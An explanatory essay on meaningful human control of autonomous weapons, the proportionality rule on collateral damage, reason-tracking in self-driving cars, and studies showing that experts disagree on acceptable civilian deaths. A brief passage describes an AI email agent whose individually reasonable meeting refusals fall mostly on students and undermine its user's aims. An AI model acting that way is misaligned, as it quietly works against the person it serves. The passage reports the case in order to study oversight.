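# Designing autonomous weapons to respond to abstract, distant reasons such as avoiding disproportionate collateral damage

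## What it means for a weapon to respond to a reason

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, for example against incoming missiles and enemy radars. The law of armed conflict requires that an attack hit the right kind of object and not harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Judging proportionality requires information about people, buildings and the state of a campaign, and a weapon's sensors measure little of this. Law, engineering and the philosophy of responsibility all bear on whether engineers and commanders can still make a weapon's behaviour depend on such a judgement.

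In an invented case, an enemy radar truck is parked beside a village clinic. The radar guides air-defence missiles that threaten an air raid planned for dawn. At five in the morning a scout reports that the clinic is closed and empty. The commander decides that protecting the raid justifies damaging the building, and launches a drone that will circle over the village until it detects a radar of this type transmitting, then dive at the source. The drone has no video link. The crew keeps the radar off until seven. By then forty patients are waiting outside the clinic and the air force has called off the raid because of fog, but when the crew switches the radar on, the drone dives at the truck.

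The drone responded to a proximal reason, "steer towards that radar signal", which is simple and close to the action it explains. The commander's distal reason was to destroy the radar only if the collateral damage (the harm that an attack on a military target incidentally causes to civilians and civilian objects) stayed in proportion to the gain. A distal reason is a plan, a law or a value. It is more general and further from the action, and it influences behaviour through proximal reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed this account for self-driving cars, with a "proximity scale" that orders reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Applying it to weapons is an inference. Between five and seven o'clock, the facts relevant to the commander's distal reason changed twice, but the drone's behaviour did not change.

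### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Diplomats and campaigners usually discuss this problem as one of meaningful human control. The advocacy group Article 36 used the phrase for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support before anybody had said in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way that engineers could design for. They did not think it was enough to have a human "in the loop", since a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has very little control over the attack.

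Their own account starts from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza published in 1998. It holds that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which depends on the mechanism that led to the action. The mechanism must respond to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act otherwise, it would, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, recognise that reason and lead the person to act otherwise. The mechanism fails this requirement when someone with agoraphobia sees a person in the street who needs rescue and accepts that they ought to help, but cannot leave the house. The mechanism must also be the agent's own, meaning that the agent has taken responsibility for it. For example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that method and cannot later blame the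 coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the mechanism beyond the human brain. If a commander acts through a drone, the mechanism includes the drone, its software, its operators and their screens. We should therefore examine the whole system, which includes the weapon and the people, procedures, rules and infrastructure around it. A weapon that cannot detect a patient may still be part of a system that can. On their account, meaningful human control is control that keeps a system's behaviour tied to human reasons and keeps people responsible for what it does. It requires two conditions, tracking and tracing.

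### Tracking, tracing and the "if it were otherwise" test

A system meets the tracking condition when its behaviour changes as the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true and well-founded belief counts as knowledge only if it also varies with the fact. Suppose rain interrupts a Wimbledon final, the broadcaster fills the gap with last year's match, and a viewer who takes the recording for live play concludes that Federer has won. Even if Federer goes on to win, the viewer's belief is not knowledge, because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost.

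For weapons, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of children at a target. A soldier relies on some method, perhaps a camera with recognition software, to find out whether children are there. The method tracks their presence if two conditionals hold:

- If children were present, the method would indicate that they were.
- If no children were present, the method would not indicate any.

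A correct result on one occasion proves neither. A faulty detector that always indicates an empty courtyard is right whenever the courtyard is empty. We also need to know what the detector would have indicated if someone had been there.

The system must get the facts right and act on them as the relevant people's reasons require. If the figures at the target were young men carrying explosives, whom the commander could in principle lawfully attack, its behaviour would have to change accordingly. A probabilistic classifier can meet this condition without being perfect, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

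The drone over the clinic tracks the radar signal well but does not respond to the commander's distal reason. It would dive whether or not there were patients, and whether or not the raid was going ahead. If an observer with live video, news of the raid and a working abort command would notice the queue of patients, understand what it meant and stop the dive in time, then the whole system does respond to that reason.

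A system can also appear to track the right thing while relying on something else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an image classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error. It was relying on snow, which lay in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Snow served as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Anyone who wants to build proportionality into a weapon will also need proxies, such as an estimated number of people in a building, because no instrument measures whether harm is excessive. Such a proxy may work for years and then fail in a situation where it no longer matches what it stands for.

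Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The standard example is a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash despite being unable to drive safely at the time, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. With weapons, the condition can fail even when everyone means well, because the person who understands the system may not be the one who accepts responsibility for it. The programmers may know a drone's limits exactly but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the drone can do.

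In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics of autonomous weapons that the robots of the time could not track the reasoning that the law requires, including reasoning about proportionality. But they argued that a person need not therefore approve each attack shortly before it happens, because people can exercise control from further away in time and space if the training, institutions and limits on use are adequate.

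Their account requires a system to track human reasons, but it does not specify whose, and those reasons may be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful human control over it, and is culpable because of that control. An engineer could therefore satisfy the tracking requirement without designing the weapon to spare the patients. Someone must first decide which reason the system should track, and for collateral damage the obvious candidate is the legal rule.

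### The proportionality rule

The rule against disproportionate collateral damage is in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on an attack not to launch one of this kind. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear after the decision that the target is not military or that the civilian harm is likely to be excessive.

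The comparison concerns what an attacker could reasonably foresee, so a later count of the dead does not by itself show a breach. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), foreseeable harm counts however late or far away it occurs. At the clinic, this would include harm to people who need treatment there next month. The words "concrete and direct" exclude speculative gains. The treaty gives no number for "excessive" and no rate of exchange between lives and military advantage, and experts who look at the same case disagree. An attacker may go ahead knowing that civilians will die, provided that the target is military, the attacker has minimised the harm and the harm is proportionate.

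Both sides of the comparison can change. The ICRC points out that destroying identical objects may bring different advantages as the wider military situation changes. In one of its examples, an attacker who sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system may weigh each strike in light of the whole assault. By the same logic, the dawn raid was a reason to attack the truck at five o'clock but no longer at seven, a change that a weapon would have missed even if it counted people perfectly.

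Autonomy makes it harder to assess a strike in advance, because the user generally does not know which object will trigger it, when, or who will be nearby. The ICRC concludes that, when activating the weapon, the user must assess every strike it could make across its whole area and period of operation, and must allow for foreseeable changes, such as a clinic opening for the day. In the ICRC's view, neither advance instructions nor a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism is a sufficient precaution on its own.

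Proportionality is easy to confuse with the rule of distinction, partly because Article 51 treats disproportionate attacks as a type of indiscriminate attack. Distinction, set out in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. It governs what an attacker may aim at, whereas proportionality governs the harm to everyone and everything else. The drone's attack satisfied distinction, because a military radar is a lawful target by its nature, but it violated proportionality.

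Proportionality seems harder to design for than distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article that defends autonomous weapons, describes distinction between regular armies as often a matter of recognising objects such as tanks, fighter jets and bunkers. Sensors can do much of this recognition, but some cases are harder. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers is a military objective only while it does so, and a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look, in sensor data, like one about to shoot. The ICRC holds that a machine cannot reliably interpret such scenes. The article replies that the law protects soldiers who clearly express surrender, and that machines can recognise gestures such as raised hands. A similar reply seems hard to make for proportionality, because a target's shape carries no information about the military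 value of destroying it at a particular time.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The drone over the village is autonomous because the commander who launched it chose only a type of radar, and it would attack any radar of that type that began to transmit there. A semi-autonomous weapon automates parts of an attack but strikes only the particular targets, or group of targets, that a person has selected. If an operator had picked out this truck and fired a missile that homed in on it, the missile would have been semi-autonomous.

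The United States draws a similar line. Its directive on autonomy in weapon systems classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 text counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Semi-autonomous weapons may engage individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

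It is unclear how specific a group of targets must be for a person to count as having selected them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is doubtful that a person still selected the targets.

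Experts and organisations also disagree over whether a definition should depend on what a weapon can do or on how its users operate it. According to reports, the American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, but its operators make the final decision on each target. On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts under the UN's conventional weapons treaty adopted by consensus a description of lethal autonomous weapons based on what a system is "capable of". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), warns that, read literally, this description could cover parts of a sensor network merely because they might contribute to an attack. ICRC (2026) had called the draft description workable and urged states not to narrow it. There is also disagreement about software that chooses targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*,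 a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, would treat such software as a weapon system in its own right, whereas the ICRC's definition excludes tools that only assist human decisions.

Whether a weapon is labeled autonomous or semi-autonomous matters much less for proportionality than these disputes might suggest. If an operator aims a semi-autonomous missile at the truck based on a two-hour-old report, the same patients die. An autonomous weapon that guards a ship on an empty sea may never endanger a civilian. The Department of Defense applies the same standard to both classes: "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

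### Four questions for any weapon or targeting process

Whether a strike tracks the rule depends on how the whole system connects the two, and four questions bring that connection into view.

1. What proxy stands for the distal reason? At the clinic, a report of an empty building stood for low civilian harm, and a radar signal stood for military advantage.
2. Who or what checks it? A scout checked the building. The drone's receiver checked the signal.
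3. When is it last checked? The scout looked at five o'clock, two hours before the strike. The receiver was still checking during the dive.
4. What happens if the facts change after that? If the radar had gone silent, the drone would have gone on circling. When the patients arrived and the air force called off the raid, nothing happened.

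## The self-driving car that must get its driver home safely

People who ride in a self-driving car want it to turn and brake when it should, but above all they want to get home unharmed. A car can carry out every command correctly and still fail at that. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) used such cars to work out what the tracking condition demands of a designer. The condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, but it does not specify how those reasons relate to one another. Without a way to order them, designers might choose among them arbitrarily. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wrote about cars that either a person or a computer can drive. They thought much of their discussion might also apply to other intelligent machines, but they did not apply it to weapons.

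### From driving tasks to a scale of reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio started from a model in traffic psychology that John Michon published in 1985. It divides driving into three levels. A driver plans the trip at the strategic level, carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking at the tactical level, and steers, brakes and accelerates at the operational level. Each level constrains the one beneath it. On this model, a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought this standard was too weak. Someone who had only chosen the destination could count as in control of a car whose workings they did not understand. Software that steers would also count as a controller in the same sense as a human driver, although only people can bear responsibility for a crash.

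Philosophers of action gave a richer account. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished between doing something intentionally (opening a door), doing it with a further intention (entering a flat to steal), and merely intending to do something later (going to the cinema tonight). Intentions can therefore lie at different distances from an action. Michael Bratman added that intentions for the future usually belong to plans, which coordinate what people do over time and with each other. People do not constantly reconsider their plans, and having a plan limits what else they can consistently intend. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are similar kinds of reasons, because they also structure many smaller intentions. Norms extend the scale beyond Michon's levels and beyond the driver, because a government or a whole society can hold them.

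Mecacci and Santoni de Sio combined these ideas in the proximity scale. Suppose a car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway to get home, and wants to get home to go to bed early and do good work the next day. These reasons all explain the same movement of the wheels. The intention to steer right is at the proximal end of the scale, the plan to go home is further out, and laws and values are at the distal end.

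Reasons are ordered from proximal to distal by how close they are to the behaviour in time and how simple they are. Only their relative order matters, so a command to steer a vehicle on Mars away from a crater is more proximal than the plan it serves, even if the vehicle obeys some 14 minutes late. People often have a distal reason without forming the proximal ones needed to act on it. A taxi passenger wants to get home but usually has no opinion about which lane to take, so the driver has to make such choices, as does a self-driving car.

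### The 2016 Tesla crash

In 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was in "autopilot" mode, and its sensors had failed to recognise the lorry. Autopilot automated only part of the driving, so the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The company argued that the car had behaved in line with its limited capabilities, and that the driver had ignored several warnings to take back the wheel.

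If only proximal reasons counted, the car was under the driver's control. It would have turned if the driver had turned the wheel, and according to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio it would have stopped in time if the driver had braked soon enough. That would be enough to establish control over an old car without automation. But this driver had two conflicting reasons. The driver wanted to leave the driving to the car, as the long inactivity at the controls showed, and also wanted to arrive safely. The car responded to the wish to hand over the driving but not to the plan to arrive safely.

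The car did not detect the lorry just before the crash, and earlier it had not detected that the driver was in no position to intervene. A car that could recognise the driver's state might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane once its warnings went unanswered, and the driver would have survived even if the car were no better at recognising lorries.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap. The driver had stopped carrying out the plan to arrive safely, and nobody had designed the car to take it over reliably. They conclude that more human intervention does not always bring more meaningful human control, and that better automation can increase such control if it makes the system respond better to the relevant reasons. The village case has a similar gap, because once the drone was in the air, neither the commander nor the drone could act on the intention to keep civilian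 harm in proportion.

### Why distal reasons are harder to design for

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that designing for distal reasons is "far more complex and full of variables" than designing for proximal ones. They add that existing cars respond to some distal reasons, since they can drive efficiently over long distances and make complex decisions on the way. But the cars respond to these reasons less reliably than to a turn of the wheel. The difficulty has at least three causes: no sensor can detect a distal reason directly, the reason acts only through many smaller choices, and the facts it depends on change over time.

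Sensors can measure the angle of a steering wheel but not safety or comfort, so engineers have to use proxies for these. Suryana's (2026) Delft doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, represents a cyclist's sense of safety by the distance to the car behind. The modelled cyclist is content as long as the car stays more than eight metres away, although a real cyclist might be frightened at nine. Military advantage is harder still to represent, since no sensor near the radar truck could detect that an air raid had been cancelled.

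Getting home safely takes hundreds of choices about speed, lanes and gaps, and choices that are each reasonable can still add up to a failure. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as that the slot is taken or the topic is peripheral. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them, and the agent undermines its user's commitment to supervising students. Someone who checked the refusals one at a time would find nothing wrong. At the clinic, too, each step by the scout, the commander and the drone looked reasonable.

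Time adds to the problem, because the longer the gap between an instruction and the action, the more often somebody or something has to check whether the reason for the instruction still holds. A car carries out a command to brake almost at once, so the situation has little chance to change. A plan to arrive safely has to keep working through fog, roadworks and perhaps a driver who falls asleep. In the village, checking would have required information from two places. Anyone outside the clinic could have seen the patients, but only the air force knew that it had called off the raid.

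### Two rules for conflicting reasons

Even a machine that could recognise all the relevant reasons would need a way to settle conflicts between them. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give a simple algorithm for a car with technology that does not yet exist:

1. Respond to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal reason.
2. Of the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

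They test the idea on two invented drivers. One, Lucy, distrusts autopilots and drives home by hand on a foggy night. Her wish to steer does not conflict with a more distal reason, so the car obeys her. Then she approaches a wreck she cannot see. Driving straight on now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car cuts the engine and swerves around the wreck.

John reaches the same spot on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and pushes the accelerator. The car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel and pulls over, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. The car puts the legal duty to rescue ahead of John's plan to go home because the duty is the more distal reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend building this particular car. Their rules put safety and regulation above individual freedom, and they point out that other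 policies could give some proximal reasons priority over distal ones.

The rules seem to produce the right result for the radar truck as the story stands. At seven o'clock the most proximal reason is "steer towards that radar signal". The more distant reasons are the intention to destroy the truck, the plan to protect the raid and the law on civilian harm. With forty patients outside the clinic and no raid to protect, diving would conflict with the law, so the first rule forbids it. The drone would keep circling or fly away. To get this result, the drone would still need some way to learn about the patients and the cancelled raid.

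Suppose the fog clears and the raid goes ahead. The patients are still there, and the radar threatens the aircrews' lives. Military advantage and civilian protection are both distal reasons, and we cannot tell from the scale which is more distal. The raid is a plan for one morning, but it serves a campaign, which may serve the defence of a country. Protecting civilians means sparing these forty people, but it is also a legal norm and a moral value. If a programmer ranks civilian protection as more distal, the drone will not carry out any attack that might harm even one civilian, although the law permits proportionate harm. With military advantage ranked as more distal, the drone will attack regardless of how many patients are there.

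Placing the proportionality rule itself at the distal end, above both considerations, would not avoid this problem. To apply the first rule, the drone would still have to determine whether diving would conflict with proportionality by causing excessive harm. The algorithm cannot determine this because it needs the answer as an input. John's duty to stop was easier to handle because the car only had to recognise an accident, whereas proportionality requires a comparison, and even experts with the same facts may disagree about the result.

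A car that cannot resolve a conflict can also usually slow down and pull over with little harm to anyone, but weapons often have no such fallback. If the drone refrains from attacking whenever it is uncertain, the patients are safe, but the radar may guide a missile to an aircraft.

### Putting numbers on reasons

A fixed ranking causes trouble even in ordinary traffic. Suryana interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles and showed them a video of a car approaching a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line makes it illegal to enter. Because a traffic law is more distal than a passenger's hurry, the two-rule algorithm would presumably keep the car behind the cyclist.

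Only one expert, a specialist in the legal side of automated vehicles, said explicitly that the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake, partly because cyclists feel uncomfortable when a car follows them closely. The experts disagreed about whether safety was a reason to stay behind or to pass. Suryana also asked whose intentions should matter most. Of the 17 experts who gave a ranking, 12 put the cyclist first, five the road policymakers, and none the passenger. The thesis concludes that cars should obey traffic law by default but may depart from it in limited ways when this serves the public good and keeps vulnerable people safe.

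It can also be unclear where a reason belongs on the scale. Suryana and colleagues independently sorted the experts' reasons into moral, strategic, tactical and operational ones, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of coders reached 0.77 on moral reasons and 0.62 on tactical ones, but only 0.11 to 0.22 on strategic reasons and 0.00 to 0.18 on operational ones. The researchers settled their differences in a meeting, which a machine can't do if it has to decide within a second which of two reasons is more distal.

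Suryana's alternative is to give each person's reason a score between 0 and 1. The driver, for example, wants to avoid delay. The driver's score stays at 1 until the car has spent ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After a longer time *t*, in seconds, it is

*R* = e<sup>−0.2(*t* − 10)</sup>

which falls below 0.7 after just under 12 seconds. The cyclist's score drops when the car comes closer than eight metres, and drops further if the car stays that close for more than five seconds. The policymaker's score drops when the car crosses the centre line. As soon as any of the scores falls below 0.7, the software requests a new route, and the route planner may then relax the ban on the opposite lane. In a simulation, a car without this addition stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the addition, it overtook the cyclist and arrived in 18 seconds.

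The 0.7 threshold shows when someone's reason is getting too little attention, but not whose reason should take priority. To decide that, Suryana compares possible paths by a weighted sum of the scores, reduced by a further factor if the weights are very unequal. With equal weights, the best-scoring of four paths left the cyclist the least room, which is odd because most of the experts had put the cyclist first. Slightly different weights could make the software choose another path.

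Numbers like these at least let other people examine and criticise the trade-off, but the scores do not determine the weights. An engineer could score military advantage and civilian harm in the same way, but would then have to decide how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, because the treaty does not specify this.

### Can the whole system supply the understanding?

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider the objection that a machine would have to understand reasons to recognise them and notice when they conflict, and that engineers may not be able to build such a machine soon. They reply that this misunderstands tracking, which requires the whole system to respond to reasons. The people in the system can supply the understanding. Designers can also build the result of human reasoning into the technology or its surroundings. A car that stops at a red light responds to the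 intentions of traffic planners without knowing anything about them. Military procedures might similarly make a weapon respond to a commander's reasons.

This seems right in principle, but it does not show that any particular system succeeds. The system that failed in 2016 also included a driver who knew what a lorry was and did not want to hit one, but this made no difference because the driver was not watching the road. People in a weapon system likewise contribute only if they have the relevant facts, enough time and a way to change what the weapon does. If designers build in human reasoning beforehand, they have to foresee the situations that matter, and they may not foresee that a clinic will open early.

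The objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2019, because language models can now interpret orders and descriptions of a scene. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which such models handled neatly presented ethical cases well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from irrelevant ones. Newer models may be better at this. Even a model with excellent judgement would not have helped a drone that had only a radar receiver and no contact with its commander.

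### The reasons people really have

The phrase "the commander's reasons" is also ambiguous. At seven o'clock the commander may still believe that the clinic is empty and intend the attack to go ahead. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations people take themselves to be acting on, from normative reasons, which count for or against an action whatever people believe. Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that a system under meaningful human control must track normative reasons. As Baum and colleagues explain the argument, it is not enough for a system to respond to whatever considerations happen to move its user.

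This amends the original account, which describes reasons largely in terms of intentions and plans. The proximity scale can stay as it is, because both proximal and distal reasons can be of either kind. The amendment matters in practice because a drone that perfectly followed the commander's intentions would attack the truck and kill patients. The patients' presence counts against the attack even if no soldier knows about it, so engineers have to connect the weapon to the facts as well as to the commander's orders. A system may fail to track a reason without anyone being culpable, so a commander who could not have known about the patients need not be to blame.

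Veluwenkamp also raised a problem for the idea that tracking shows who is responsible. According to some moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, whatever makes the world better gives everyone a reason to act. The commander, the programmer and the drone's manufacturer would then all have the same reason to protect the patients' lives. If the drone responded to that reason, we could not tell from its response whose reasons it was tracking.

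Baum and colleagues answer that these reasons belong to people in particular roles. The research-group leader has a duty to supervise certain students because she is their supervisor, even if education matters to everyone. This answer fits the law of armed conflict quite well, since the duty to refrain from launching a disproportionate attack falls on those who plan or decide on it.

### Instructions for AI agents

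Baum and colleagues apply the idea of distal reasons to AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If users had to approve every action, the agent would save them no work, and if they only reviewed its overall behaviour, they would discover some harms too late. They therefore recommend that users write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should consider when specific rules do not settle a case, and the conditions under which it must turn to a human. Users later inspect what the agent did and revise the agenda. For example, the research-group leader might notice the pattern of refused students and tell the agent to give those students priority.

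The agenda treats reasons as defaults with exceptions, whereas the two-rule algorithm ranks them once and for all. For example, the agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but not when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues also assume that the same fact can count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. This is often true in war. Delaying an attack by an hour protects civilians if the clinic is about to close, but endangers them if it is about to open.

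Using such an agenda for weapons would be harder, because much of its value comes from repeated correction. The group leader can apologise to her students and change the instructions, but a review after a strike can only protect people in later strikes. An instruction to consult a human is also useless to a drone that cannot contact one. Baum and colleagues accept that people should wait to deploy high-risk agents that need this kind of oversight until someone can build the mechanisms it requires.

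Other researchers have adapted tracking and tracing to new fields or tried to measure them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses the two conditions to define what it means for scientists to control research that relies on machine learning. Suryana found in the Delft thesis that data on the behaviour of cars and drivers can reveal some aspects of tracking but cannot alone show whether the tracing condition holds.

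*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns the conditions into a measure of compliance for cyber weapons. It assesses tracking by whether people can understand and predict the weapon, and tracing by whether they can audit it, and it gives the most weight to whether they can override it. The drone over the village would lose points because it has no override, but it could score very well on understanding and prediction because it responds only to a radar signal.

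## Military and academic experts asked to judge proportionality

A weapon can't determine from a ranking of reasons or a set of scores whether civilian harm would be excessive, so people have to supply that answer, and experts are the obvious people to ask. If lawyers, philosophers and officers who considered the same attack roughly agreed on how many civilian deaths would be too many, engineers could try to build a machine that gave the same answer. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested how far such experts agree.

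### Two targets and a limit on civilian deaths

The experiment had 1,483 participants: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes the scenarios and results in detail.

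Participants read about a war in which State B has invaded State A without justification to annex territory. In one scenario, A can bomb B's military headquarters, which would seriously damage B's ability to run the war. In the other, A can bomb a fairly small airbase, one of three that B uses. Both targets are close to densely populated areas, and the opportunity to strike will probably be gone by tomorrow. The researchers also specified that A could not gain the same advantage in a less harmful way, so that participants would judge only proportionality.

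Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose one of four answers. They could say that A may attack only if no civilians would die, that A may attack almost regardless of how many civilians would die, that A may attack only if deaths stayed below a number they filled in, or that they could not give a reasoned answer. For a target of real military value, the first two answers conflict with the proportionality rule, and the experts chose them less often than the public did. On average, the experts also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the rule would suggest, while the public did not clearly distinguish between the two.

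The experts therefore seemed to understand the rule, but the limits they named varied enormously. The table covers only the participants who named a limit. The "middle half" is the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

| Target | Group | Answers | Median limit | Width of the middle half | Mean limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Academics | 66 | 125 | 450 | 2,027 |
| Headquarters | Officers | 99 | 50 | 183 | 11,448 |
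| Headquarters | Public | 196 | 47.5 | 90 | 53,393 |
| Airbase | Academics | 69 | 50 | 85 | 527 |
| Airbase | Officers | 99 | 50 | 80 | 30,888 |
| Airbase | Public | 160 | 40 | 88 | 90,259 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics set the limit at 50 deaths or fewer, and another quarter at 500 or more. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart. A few very large answers raised the means far above the medians.

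People distinguish large numbers less finely than small ones, so their answers should vary more when the limits they give are high. Statman and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the range of the middle half of the answers by the median, and counted a ratio of 1 or less as reasonable agreement. They split the officers and the academics into Americans and others, and none of the four groups had a ratio that low for either target. Non-American academics came closest, with 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers agreed least, with 5.43 for the same target.

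The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as which target came first and whether the text mentioned an estimate of 30 deaths. These details seemed to influence academics about as much as the public, although the evidence was statistically weak. The researchers found no such effect among officers.

Statman and colleagues conclude that civilians cannot rely on the proportionality rule for protection, even when both sides try to follow it. They would keep the rule, because experts can recognise an attack whose civilian harm is plainly excessive, and the treaty's drafters may have had only such cases in mind. But they think courts should rarely convict anyone for breaking it. They also think civilians get more dependable protection from the separate duty to cause no more harm than an attack requires.

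### Why the experts disagreed

More experience does not seem to make experts agree more. Officers who had been in combat answered much like those who had not, and lawyers answered much like philosophers. But American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreed less among themselves.

Experts' judgments of proportionality also vary with their politics. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon gave 331 practising lawyers and legal academics one of 16 versions of a plan for a targeted killing. The versions combined four levels of military importance with four levels of harm to people's rights. According to the summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, participants were more likely to judge a plan proportionate when its military importance was higher and less likely when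 it did more harm to rights. But the average probability of judging a plan proportionate was 90.9% among hawks, 78.1% among centrists and 52.1% among doves.

Later surveys of the general public found a similar divide. *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026) describes six studies in which Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler asked thousands of Israelis and Americans about a strike on a headquarters. Right-leaning participants accepted more civilian deaths than left-leaning ones, even when the countries in the scenario were fictional. The difference was mainly associated with how much weight people gave to avoiding harm and to fairness.

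The officers and academics may have disagreed partly because the scenarios contained so little information. The jurist Mordechai Kremnitzer, in a reply published with the 2019 report, suggests three sources of disagreement: the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions, and different estimates of what the attack would achieve. A fuller military briefing or a discussion with colleagues and legal advisers might bring the estimates closer together. The experiment cannot separate these sources, and its most important comparison uses 66 academics and 99 officers. Better conditions would probably reduce the disagreement, but the political differences suggest that much of it would remain.

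### No common unit

The experiment asked people to convert military value into a number of lives. If *V* is the value of an attack and *N* is the largest acceptable number of civilian deaths, the conversion could in the simplest case be

*N* = *kV*

A machine that used this formula would need both *V* and *k*. No one has a unit for *V*. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of the coefficient *k*, in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

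As with the radar truck, the value of the airbase depends on events elsewhere. If A had already destroyed B's other two bases, bombing the last one might ground B's whole air force, but a drone above it would still detect the same runway and houses. Headquarters staff could send the drone an updated value, but they would be estimating too. According to the scenarios, nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the outcome of the war or the number of lives lost.

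Kremnitzer proposes translating military advantage into lives saved wherever possible, so that it is measured in the same unit as civilian harm. He also suggests that commanders ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would accept as justified if the enemy made a similar attack. Both methods could expose bias and careless thinking. Judging proportionality would still require a forecast of how the war would go without the attack, and people would still disagree about how much risk soldiers should bear to spare enemy civilians.

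### When reasons do not single out one action

The experts may disagree because some of them are wrong, or because the reasons themselves do not settle the matter. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) describes the second possibility as "reasons underdetermination", in which the reasons make neither option better than the other but do not make them equally good either.

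The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither need be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal, because then a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for most people it would not. Similarly, if destroying the headquarters exactly balanced 125 civilian deaths, a 126th would make the attack excessive, which hardly anyone believes.

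Kozlovski distinguishes this from incommensurability, the lack of a common unit of measurement. People can often compare things without a unit. An immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas, although nobody can measure justice. Similarly, people can recognise that destroying one lorry does not justify killing a thousand civilians. The lack of a unit makes comparison difficult only when the options are more closely matched.

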